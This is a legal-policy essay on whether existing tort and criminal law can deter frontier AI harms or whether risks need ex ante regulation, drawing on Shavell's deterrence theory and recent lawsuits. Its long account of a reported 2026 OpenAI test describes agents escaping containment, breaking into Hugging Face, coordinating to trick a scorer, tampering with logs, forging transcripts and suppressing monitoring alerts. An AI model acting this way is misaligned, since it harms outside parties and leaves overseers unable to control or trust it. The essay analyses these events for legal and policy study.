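# Whether existing criminal and tort law can deter harms from frontier AI, or risks must be regulated before deployment

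## How law deters harm before and after it happens

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. People harmed by one of these models can already sue the company that built it, and prosecutors can in some cases bring charges. People disagree about whether the threat of lawsuits and prosecution makes the companies careful enough. Those who doubt it want rules on dangerous capabilities, safety tests and very large training runs that apply before any harm occurs.

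Lawmakers are already choosing between these courses. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that US state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150. The subjects range from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, and two laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, specifically address the safety of frontier models. Tort law, the mostly judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation, covers AI companies by default because it imposes on everyone a general duty to take reasonable care. But in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose frontier models, so a company deciding how much to spend on safety had to guess how a judge would treat it.

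A model's developer is the company that trains it, as distinct from those who use the model or build products on it. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by public release or inside the company. Harm can occur before deployment, including during a capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack unaided. In one hypothetical case that van der Merwe and colleagues describe, researchers evaluating a new model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages property on millions of machines. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26, or a hundred million billion billion. Some rules, such as the EU's AI Act, use training compute to decide which models to cover (Choi 2024, *Negligence Liability for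 AI Developers*).

### Three points at which the law can act

A legislature or regulator can require precautions in advance and punish a company that fails to take them with a fine or, in a serious case, a criminal charge. Or the law can impose damages or punishment only after harm occurs. Lawyers call rules that bind before any harm "ex ante" and liability that follows harm "ex post".

Traffic law deters harm in three ways. It tells drivers to stop at red lights, fines those who do not, and makes a driver who hits someone pay for the injury. Choi observes that a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a citation but has not committed negligence, since a negligence claim requires an actual injury. The equivalent rule for an AI developer might be a duty to run a capability evaluation before release. A regulator could fine a developer for skipping the test even if the model turned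 out to be harmless. A tort claimant could sue only after the model caused harm, and could then use the missing test as evidence.

Liability after harm is still partly preventive, because a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to avoid it. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that preventive rules are more valuable where harm is irreversible or arrives too fast for a remedy to matter, as with an attack on critical infrastructure. But such rules require someone to predict the harm before it happens, and a rule based on a poor prediction may cover a great deal of harmless activity. They also point out that compliance costs fall first on developers, who usually pass them on to customers, while waiting until harm occurs leaves victims to bear the loss first and then seek compensation through a process that may be slow and uncertain.

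### Fault, strict liability and the guilty mind

A company is liable in negligence when its failure to take reasonable care causes harm. The claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury that would not otherwise have happened and was not too remote or unforeseeable. The standard of proof is "more likely than not". A jury usually decides what was reasonable, and Choi notes that following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry is lax. Breaking a safety statute is strong evidence that a defendant failed to take reasonable care, and is sometimes conclusive.

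Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however much care it took. Courts apply this rule mainly to unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and are slow to add others. Product liability, the law on defective goods, combines strict liability with negligence, in a mix that varies between US states.

Punitive damages are money a court awards beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter. Criminal law usually also requires proof of mens rea, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness, so a prosecutor has to prove something about what the defendant knew or meant as well as what happened.

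### The arithmetic of deterrence

Steven Shavell, a scholar of law and economics at Harvard Law School, developed much of the economic theory of how law deters harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the basic model. A company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes the total of precaution costs and expected harm, x + p(x)h. If the company always pays h when an accident happens, its own expected costs are also x + p(x)h, so it chooses that level of care.

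Suppose a precaution costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion harm from 4% to 1%. These figures are invented, and a real developer would be guessing at both percentages. The precaution reduces expected harm from $80 million to $20 million a year, which saves society $10 million more than the precaution costs. A company that would certainly have to pay for the harm if it happened makes the same calculation and takes the precaution.

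Now suppose the company expects courts to hold it liable only half the time, perhaps because victims will not trace the harm back to it or the evidence will be too weak. Taking the precaution would then reduce its expected payments from $40 million to $10 million. That saves $30 million, but the precaution still costs $50 million, so the company does not take it. The company need not be reckless or misinformed to decide this, because it counts only the costs it expects to bear.

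If a court would hold the company liable only half the time, doubling the award restores the incentive. When the company must pay $4 billion if found liable, half of it in punitive damages, the precaution is again worth $60 million to it. The general rule is to set the award at the harm divided by the probability of liability, so a one-in-ten chance calls for ten times the harm. This works only if the company can pay the award.

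The calculation comes out differently under negligence, because a company that took reasonable care owes nothing even if the accident happens. Under Judge Learned Hand's classic test, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. The precaution here lowers the risk without removing it, so a court applying the test correctly would compare its $50 million cost with the $60 million of expected harm it prevents, and would find a company that didn't take it negligent.

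| Rule | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | Expected yearly cost with it | Does the company take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, courts always impose it | $80 million | $70 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, imposed half the time | $40 million | $60 million | No |
| Strict liability, imposed half the time, award doubled | $80 million | $70 million | Yes |
| Negligence, careless company always liable | $80 million | $50 million | Yes |
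| Negligence, careless company liable half the time | $40 million | $50 million | No |

In this example, strict liability stops deterring the company once the chance of liability drops below about 83%. Negligence works down to 62.5%, because taking reasonable care removes all of the company's expected liability instead of three-quarters of it. This advantage depends on the court knowing what care was due. Besides establishing that the company caused the harm and measuring it, which is all strict liability requires, the court must work out what the company should have done and find out what it did.

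Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution also pays nothing for the remaining 1% chance of a $2 billion loss. Suppose the activity is worth $60 million a year to the company and nothing to anybody else. The precaution costs $50 million and the remaining risk an expected $20 million, so society would be better off without the activity. The company would give it up under strict liability, but under negligence it pays only for the precaution, keeps $10 million and continues. Shavell calls this a problem of activity level, as opposed to level of care, and attributes it to what courts are willing to examine. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of an SUV that hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others or whether a lighter car would have sufficed.

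The expected cost of a criminal fine can be calculated like that of damages, by multiplying the amount by the chance of conviction. Prison is harder to put in monetary terms, which is partly why it is useful. Shavell points out that fear of imprisonment may persuade someone to take care when the risk of losing assets would not.

### Shavell's four factors

Injurers do not always pay damages equal to the harm they cause, and regulators do not know everything about the risks. If either liability or safety regulation worked perfectly, there would be little need for the other. Because neither does, the choice between them depends on which failure is worse in a given field. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) bases the comparison on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and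 what each system costs to run.

When companies understand their own activities better than the state does, that is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. A regulator who misjudges what a precaution costs, or how well it works, will sometimes require the wrong one. Strict liability avoids this problem by letting the company choose its precautions and making it pay for any harm that results. Negligence does not avoid it, because a court must decide what proper care is, and for this purpose the 2005 survey groups negligence with regulation. The argument favors regulation instead where a public authority knows more than the companies it oversees. The case for liability is also weaker where nobody knows much. Choi notes that if a company has no superior knowledge for strict liability to draw out, the rule only penalizes it.

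One reason to regulate is that some injurers cannot pay for the harm they cause. A company can lose no more than it owns, so liability gives it no incentive to prevent the part of a possible harm that exceeds its assets. This is known as the judgment-proof problem. A rule that requires precautions directly does not depend on the company being able to pay for an accident. But the rule still needs a sanction for breach, and a fine does little to deter a company with no assets left to lose. Shavell accepts that regulation may need the threat of criminal punishment in such cases.

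*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2011) finds that liability's incentives also weaken to the degree that injurers might never face a claim, as with the company that faces liability only half the time. Some harms are hard to notice. People exposed to an odourless, invisible carcinogen, for example, may not know they have been harmed. Other harms are large in total but too small for any one victim to hire a lawyer. An inspector, by contrast, does not need a victim to come forward. Larger awards can make up for missing lawsuits in theory, but they make the ability to pay matter more. If the chance of liability is one in ten, the $2 billion harm calls for a $20 billion award, and a company that could have paid for the harm itself may be far from able to pay that much.

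Running costs generally favour liability, because the legal system spends nothing until harm occurs. In the example above, a company that takes the precaution has an accident about once a century. A regulator checking compliance every year would make a hundred inspections in that time, compared with one lawsuit under liability. Shavell (2012) shows in a simple model that negligence inherently has this cost advantage, and suggests that this is why courts examine a defendant's behaviour in more detail than regulators usually do. Regulation can still cost less where compliance is easy to see, as with the height of a factory chimney, or where random checks are enough. Liability can also be expensive when pollution affects millions of people, because each claim needs its own measure of damages.

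These last considerations conflict when an accident is very unlikely but large enough to bankrupt the company responsible. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* counts rarity as a reason to prefer the tort system, since writing and enforcing rules is slow and expensive, but counts a company's inability to pay as a reason to prefer regulation. The four factors don't include a method for weighing these reasons against each other. Doing so requires estimates of how large the harm could be, how much the company could pay and how much it would cost to monitor the company.

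Shavell thought existing law mostly balanced liability and regulation well. In the working-paper version, Shavell (1983) concluded that the activities society leaves mainly to tort law tend to have the features that suit liability, while those it regulates heavily, especially serious hazards to health or the environment, tend to have the features that call for direct control. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* finds that using both together is generally better than using either alone.

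Liability can deter too much as well as too little. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that judicial mistakes make lawsuits unpredictable, and that this risk keeps firms out of activities that would benefit society. They propose that the state gather some information about risk in advance and use it to set safety standards. A firm that met the standards would face smaller penalties in court, and in some situations none.

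## What the law did after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a worm that escapes a capability evaluation and damages other people's computers. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Hundreds of agents (copies of a model that work through long tasks on their own) left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had nothing to do with the test. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible, so nobody had to prove where the attack came from, which is ordinarily one of the obstacles to a lawsuit.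 This makes the case a fairly easy test for existing law.

### The attack and the known harm

The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI's technical report in which agents went from a first foothold to administrator control across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours.

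The best count of the agents comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The contractor, Greenblatt (2026), reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

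The known harm is modest. The agents allegedly obtained confidential information, including credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. The public broadcaster KQED reported that just after the disclosure it was still unclear whether they had also taken customer or partner data. Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion itself. According to MBHB's *AI News Roundup*, it used open-source AI tools, one of them Chinese, because the safety restrictions on commercial models blocked its requests.

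Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. California's lawyers write that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Saunders writes in *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam* that OpenAI discovered from its own logs that an agent had escaped, and that the two companies first spoke around July 20. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI did not connect its agent to the hack until Hugging Face went public on July 16. In each account, Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, although the evidence was in OpenAI's logs for more than a week.

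### The victim did not sue

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim for damages, but it had not brought one by the end of September. Tyler Whitmer, who founded the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" for this, but did not specify them in the quoted remarks. Likely ones are that Hugging Face's business depends on good relations with the companies that build models, that its measurable losses may not justify years of litigation, and that a trial would examine its own security as well as OpenAI's. Hugging Face instead cooperated with OpenAI. OpenAI said that the two companies were preparing a fuller report together, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, supplied a statement for OpenAI's announcement.

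Hugging Face called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. No federal charge has come to light, though an investigation could be under way unannounced. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, lists civil suits over ChatGPT by at least eight other states, but no prosecution. Prosecutors would also struggle to choose a charge, because no existing crime clearly fits a company whose software broke in without anyone's instruction.

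### Whether OpenAI had to report it

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define identically. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the company arguably had no duty to report the attack under any of the three laws.

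The definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack caused no such harm. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". If any of these elements is missing, the developer need not report.

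Arnold and Llerena thought that the models might have deceived OpenAI. But one could also say that the models had used every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The requirement about evaluations looked easier to meet, since OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking skill in a controlled setting, not an attack on a real company. Catastrophic risk was the hardest element to establish. Most improvements in a model's capabilities add to the danger it could pose, and an incident with limited monetary loss and no injuries is far from the mass casualties that the statutes address.

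Later evidence strengthens the case on deception. Greenblatt reports that agents coordinated to trick the scorer and tried to tamper with logs, and METR found signs of forgery in 7% of the transcripts it examined. The doubt about catastrophic risk remains. The findings on deception also came out only on August 26, more than a month after the attack, from an investigation that OpenAI could have refused. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting duty is meant to produce information, but these laws make the duty depend on facts that may come to light only after somebody has reported. Even when a company must report, it has to give little more than the date and a brief summary.

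California lawmakers told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following state law. State senator Scott Wiener believes SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but have since called for a stronger version of SB 53, the less strict compromise that followed. OpenAI also informed the European Union's AI Office, though LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European duty to report also has important limits.

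### Demands from the states and a suit by a nonprofit

State attorneys general can demand documents without relying on a reporting law. In early August, 15 of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). According to the news site Forkast, the letter covered pre-release models, safety policies and testing procedures, and warned of sanctions if OpenAI failed to keep the documents. Such a letter protects evidence for a possible lawsuit without committing any state to sue. California Attorney General Rob Bonta went further, opening a formal investigation and then serving OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

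On September 29, LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco in the first lawsuit over the attack to draw wide notice, though LASST had lost nothing in the attack. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the "unlawful" part of that law, a plaintiff can sue over a violation of another statute. LASST relied on the state's computer-crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system, or causing someone to access it, without permission. A civil court would therefore apply a criminal prohibition even though no prosecutor had charged anyone.

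To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, LASST must show that it was itself injured, and it points to dozens of hours that its staff diverted from other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack. It must also show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Since January 2026 a California statute has barred AI developers and users from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but that does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew of the break-in. LASST therefore alleges that employees or officers acted with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). METR found that some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", but it is unsettled whether a court would treat an agent's reasoning as the company's knowledge.

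LASST wants an injunction, a court order that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. It asks for no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

### California's complaint

Bonta sued on November 16, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which reports that the BBC described the suit as apparently the first by a US state over the incident. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. The state still has to prove the allegations described below.

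One claim is public nuisance, an old part of the law that covers unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as the use of a road or a river. A state can ask a court to end a nuisance without waiting for a particular victim to claim a loss. Bonta argues that the way OpenAI develops models is a public nuisance because it endangers the public, its institutions and critical infrastructure. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, relays fears from the complaint about power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems and financial institutions, none of which were harmed in July.

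The other claim falls under the same Unfair Competition Law that LASST used, but California's version relies heavily on accusations of deception. The state alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it was breaking its own internal policies and continuing to test the models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. Because this argument depends on OpenAI's promises, it would be harder to use against a developer that had said nothing about how it tests its models, though the nuisance claim would still apply.

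Much will depend on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The state calls it "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, found it hard to imagine that OpenAI expected its agents to get out or to attempt anything so elaborate. Both views can be right, because the legal test is what a careful company would have foreseen, not only what OpenAI expected. The most damaging facts are dates in LASST's complaint, much of which draws on the technical report and METR's investigation. Agents had reached the internet by May 26. OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. If those dates are correct, OpenAI knew that something had gone wrong before it resumed the tests, though how much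 its staff understood has yet to be established.

The state also alleges that Hugging Face was one case among many. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI recently admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the incidents in the complaint, including ones at the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In another, agents gained administrator access to the system where OpenAI keeps its credentials. The company has also told dozens of outside organisations that agents got into their computers. Some of the more than 80 incidents may have been trivial escapes that affected nobody outside the company, and without a description of each one, outsiders can't tell how many resembled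 the attack on Hugging Face.

Bonta says OpenAI has withheld that description. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, and to strengthened safeguards. Pusateri also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about Bonta's choice of defendant, but it is a weak legal defence, because if every major lab had identified the problem, it is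 harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

The state wants an injunction, an order to stop the alleged nuisance, the surrender of profits from the practices it calls unlawful, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted each loss of control, 80 of them would bring the total to $200,000. If it counted each attacking agent, 700 would bring it to $1.75 million. If it counted each person OpenAI misled, a million people would bring it to $2.5 billion. The profits would also be hard to measure, because an internal test earns nothing by itself and the court would have to decide what share of later revenue came from it.

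The injunction may matter more than the money because a judge who granted it could set conditions on how OpenAI tests its models. A regulator might set similar conditions, but the judge's would bind only one company and would come after an attack. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, and on September 28 it made a similar request, asking the court to block the development of new models without independent oversight.

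California's case is still at an early stage, and no ruling on the accusations has emerged. Bonta repeated them in a newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Incidents at other companies

Pusateri's point about other labs has some support. Anthropic disclosed hacking incidents that occurred during its own security evaluations, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) covered them together with OpenAI's at the start of August. The evidence about Google and Meta is less clear. They, Anthropic and OpenAI were the four companies that let METR test internal models and review private evidence for its first *Frontier Risk Report*. According to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI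 companies, but this is an outside group's finding rather than a disclosure by Google or Meta.

These incidents differ in seriousness, and few are known to have hurt an outsider, as the attack on Hugging Face did. But they make it less likely that July's events came from one company's unusual carelessness. Lotz refers to reports of tens of thousands of other possible examples of agents behaving problematically. If even a small fraction involve somebody else's computers, the few lawsuits so far cover very little of what has happened.

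### Speed, information and who has reason to sue

Hugging Face dated the attack to July 11. LASST sued 80 days later and California 128 days later. That is quick for litigation this complex, and the delay does little damage when the loss is modest and the defendant can pay. But a court order in November could not undo the harm to patients from a July attack on a hospital system. Deterrence, though, depends on what a company expects rather than how fast a court moves. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that in August, before either suit, OpenAI was already promising more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. The timing doesn't show whether OpenAI made these promises out of fear of liability, embarrassment, or the need to keep control of its own systems.

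The plaintiffs learned most of what they know because OpenAI chose to publish it. LASST built much of its account from the company's technical report and METR's investigation. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later OpenAI research report which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival that sees this could reasonably decide to publish less. Subpoenas are meant to obtain information that companies don't publish, but the state says its subpoena produced very little in the six or seven weeks before it sued. Mackenzie Arnold has since argued, in a statement published by LawAI, that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and that the law should require incident reporting and back it with powers to investigate.

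Nobody had much reason to sue for compensation. The attack was a near miss, meaning that it did little harm but showed that much greater harm was possible, and damages would normally reflect the harm done. If Hugging Face had sued and won, OpenAI would have owed roughly what the break-in cost Hugging Face, plus any punitive award. In Shavell's terms, OpenAI would not have paid for the worse accidents that the same carelessness risked. California's claims avoid this problem because neither penalties nor an injunction depends on the size of anyone's loss. But they do require an elected official who chooses to bring the case and has the staff to pursue it. In that respect, the suit is more like enforcement by a regulator than a tort claim by an injured company.

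All the harm arose during internal testing. Pennsylvania's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but Arnold and Llerena stress that everything happened before any external deployment. A law that required safety tests only before public release would not have covered the attack, because the test itself was the dangerous activity. Negligence, nuisance and computer-crime law apply whether or not a model has been released, so LASST and California could invoke laws that legislators had not written with AI testing in mind.

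## The case that existing law is enough

People who think existing law is enough see no problem in suing over the Hugging Face attack under laws written for other purposes. They think general law already forbids most of the harms people fear from AI, and that courts can apply it to new facts without waiting for a legislature to define the technology. Some would leave developers open to ordinary negligence suits, while others would hold people who misuse a model responsible and leave its developer mostly alone.

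### Old offences and new tools

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that the United States needed a central AI regulator. Soon afterwards, the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, replied in *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch* that laws, agencies and courts already exist to deal with actual harms. The Center wants the law to examine what people did and the harm they caused, rather than the AI they used. A property company that uses AI to screen out buyers on grounds such as race should answer for discrimination, a criminal who uses ChatGPT to defraud someone should answer for fraud, and the victim of a deepfake that amounts to libel should be able to sue.

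The Center adds that biotechnology, nanotechnology and the internet all came under existing legal principles, such as those of tort, contract and consumer protection. Biotechnology is a mixed precedent, because some of the existing statutes that US regulators applied to it require a company to get approval before selling a new drug. Someone could accept the Center's history and still want AI models to need approval before release.

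A person commits the wrong in each of the Center's examples. But in the Hugging Face attack, nobody is known to have told the agents to break in, so there may be no criminal to pursue. Negligence law covers part of this gap, because a company can be careless without intending harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user telling a model to make money, and the model hacking into bank accounts to do it. They think the developer could plausibly be liable under current law for failing to guard against this, even if neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted the theft.

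A lawsuit from November 2026 shows how a general statute might apply to frontier AI. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law that LASST used. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the groups win, a judge could issue orders to all five developers without a legislature first having to define frontier AI. The groups still have to prove the allegations and, like LASST, show that they were themselves injured.

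### Judging harm on evidence

A court considers a harm after it has happened, so it can find out which model was involved, what the company knew and what a precaution would have cost. A regulator writing rules in advance has to guess all of this, and the Center doubts that politicians or regulators know how people and firms will use AI. To write a useful testing rule in 2023, a regulator would have had to imagine 1,200 agents sharing an unsanctioned message board, while a jury hearing the Hugging Face case only has to decide whether a careful company would have resumed the tests on July 7.

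Van der Merwe and colleagues, who would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, accept much of this. They note that regulators must keep updating their requirements as the technology changes, while courts can decide each case on its own facts. They also think companies would find it harder to influence many courts in different states than a single agency.

Courts can sometimes act before the worst harm happens. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend was about to put her in immediate danger by returning to ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. Within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on May 6 and to give the woman's lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued. The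 order was possible because she knew who threatened her and which account he used. Future victims of a cyberattack by an unreleased model could not seek a similar order, because they would not know that they were in danger or whom to sue.

### Rules for uses instead of models

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research group fast.ai, objects to making developers responsible for what other people do with their models. In remarks that Willison (2024) reproduced, he compares a model to a web browser, a calculator or a word processor, because the creator of any of these cannot ensure that nobody uses it for harm. He argues that if the law holds creators liable anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to create such tools. He would instead regulate risky applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. A hospital that uses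 a model to check prescriptions knows its patients and can test the model on that task, while the developer may not know the hospital is using it.

Howard's argument against regulating models only partly supports relying on existing law, because Howard also wants rules for high-risk uses, some of which would be new. Howard's worry about liability applies mainly to a rule that would make developers pay for every misuse, which negligence does not do. The comparison with a word processor is weaker for agents, because a word processor cannot carry out a break-in by itself. In the July attack, OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so a rule covering only hospitals, police forces or power companies would not have applied.

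### Who can afford the rules

Large firms can gain from regulation that costs their smaller rivals more. The International Center for Law & Economics is therefore not surprised that OpenAI's chief executive favoured a strong regulator, and expects such an agency to grow close to the companies it oversees. It also warns that heavy rules would hold back AI tools that could combat misuse. Safety restrictions similarly hindered Hugging Face during the attack, although AI companies had set those restrictions themselves.

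The strength of this argument depends on whom a rule covers. Licensing every company that builds on a model would burden thousands of small firms. A rule for the few companies that train the largest models would fall mainly on incumbents, though it might discourage new entrants. Lawsuits also favour large firms, as Howard's remark about legal teams implies. A start-up might not survive a single lawsuit, whereas OpenAI can defend dozens at once.

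### What the chatbot death cases have settled

The best evidence that existing law can deal with AI comes from suits over suicides and a killing. Sewell Setzer III killed himself in 2024, at age 14, after forming a romantic and sexual attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in central Florida, let most of Garcia's claims proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) recounts. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that welcomed the ruling, noted that the claims could proceed against all the defendants.

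Conway rejected two defences that could have ended the case. The first was that product liability law did not apply. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the ruling means that Character.AI may count as a product. Conway allowed product liability claims over defects in the app's design, such as the lack of an age check, but not over the ideas expressed in it. The second defence was that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech.

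A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided only that Garcia might win. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before any trial or appeal. Other judges can follow the ruling but do not have to.

*Raine v. OpenAI* could go further. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes seven claims, four of them alleging defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. The others are for unfair competition, wrongful death and the claims Adam could have brought had he lived. OpenAI called the death "a tragedy" but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025),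 the company told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use.

The case is still in its early stages. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped it with 11 others and put challenges to the plaintiffs' pleadings on hold. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, in litigation that could last years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). More families have sued since, including one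 in October over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). None of these cases has reached a verdict.

Some of the families accuse OpenAI of breaking criminal statutes to prove that it was careless, a doctrine called negligence per se. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the eight cases in the motion that led to the consolidation cite California's crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one of those four also cites manslaughter. This fits the argument that the conduct is already illegal. But the families may have to explain who acted "deliberately" when a chatbot wrote the words, the same difficulty LASST has with "knowingly".

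State governments are using general law too. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, mainly alleging that it had claimed harmful products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. With Florida's earlier suit, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel. If one court misjudges the technology, the others need not repeat the mistake, but the courts could also disagree about what the law requires of OpenAI.

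### Proving what the company should have done

A plaintiff in a negligence case has to name the precaution that the company should have taken. The Raines can do this unusually well because they point to precautions that OpenAI could hardly deny having thought of. They allege that before launching the model Adam used, OpenAI removed a safeguard that automatically ended conversations about suicide, and that its monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but no one acted.

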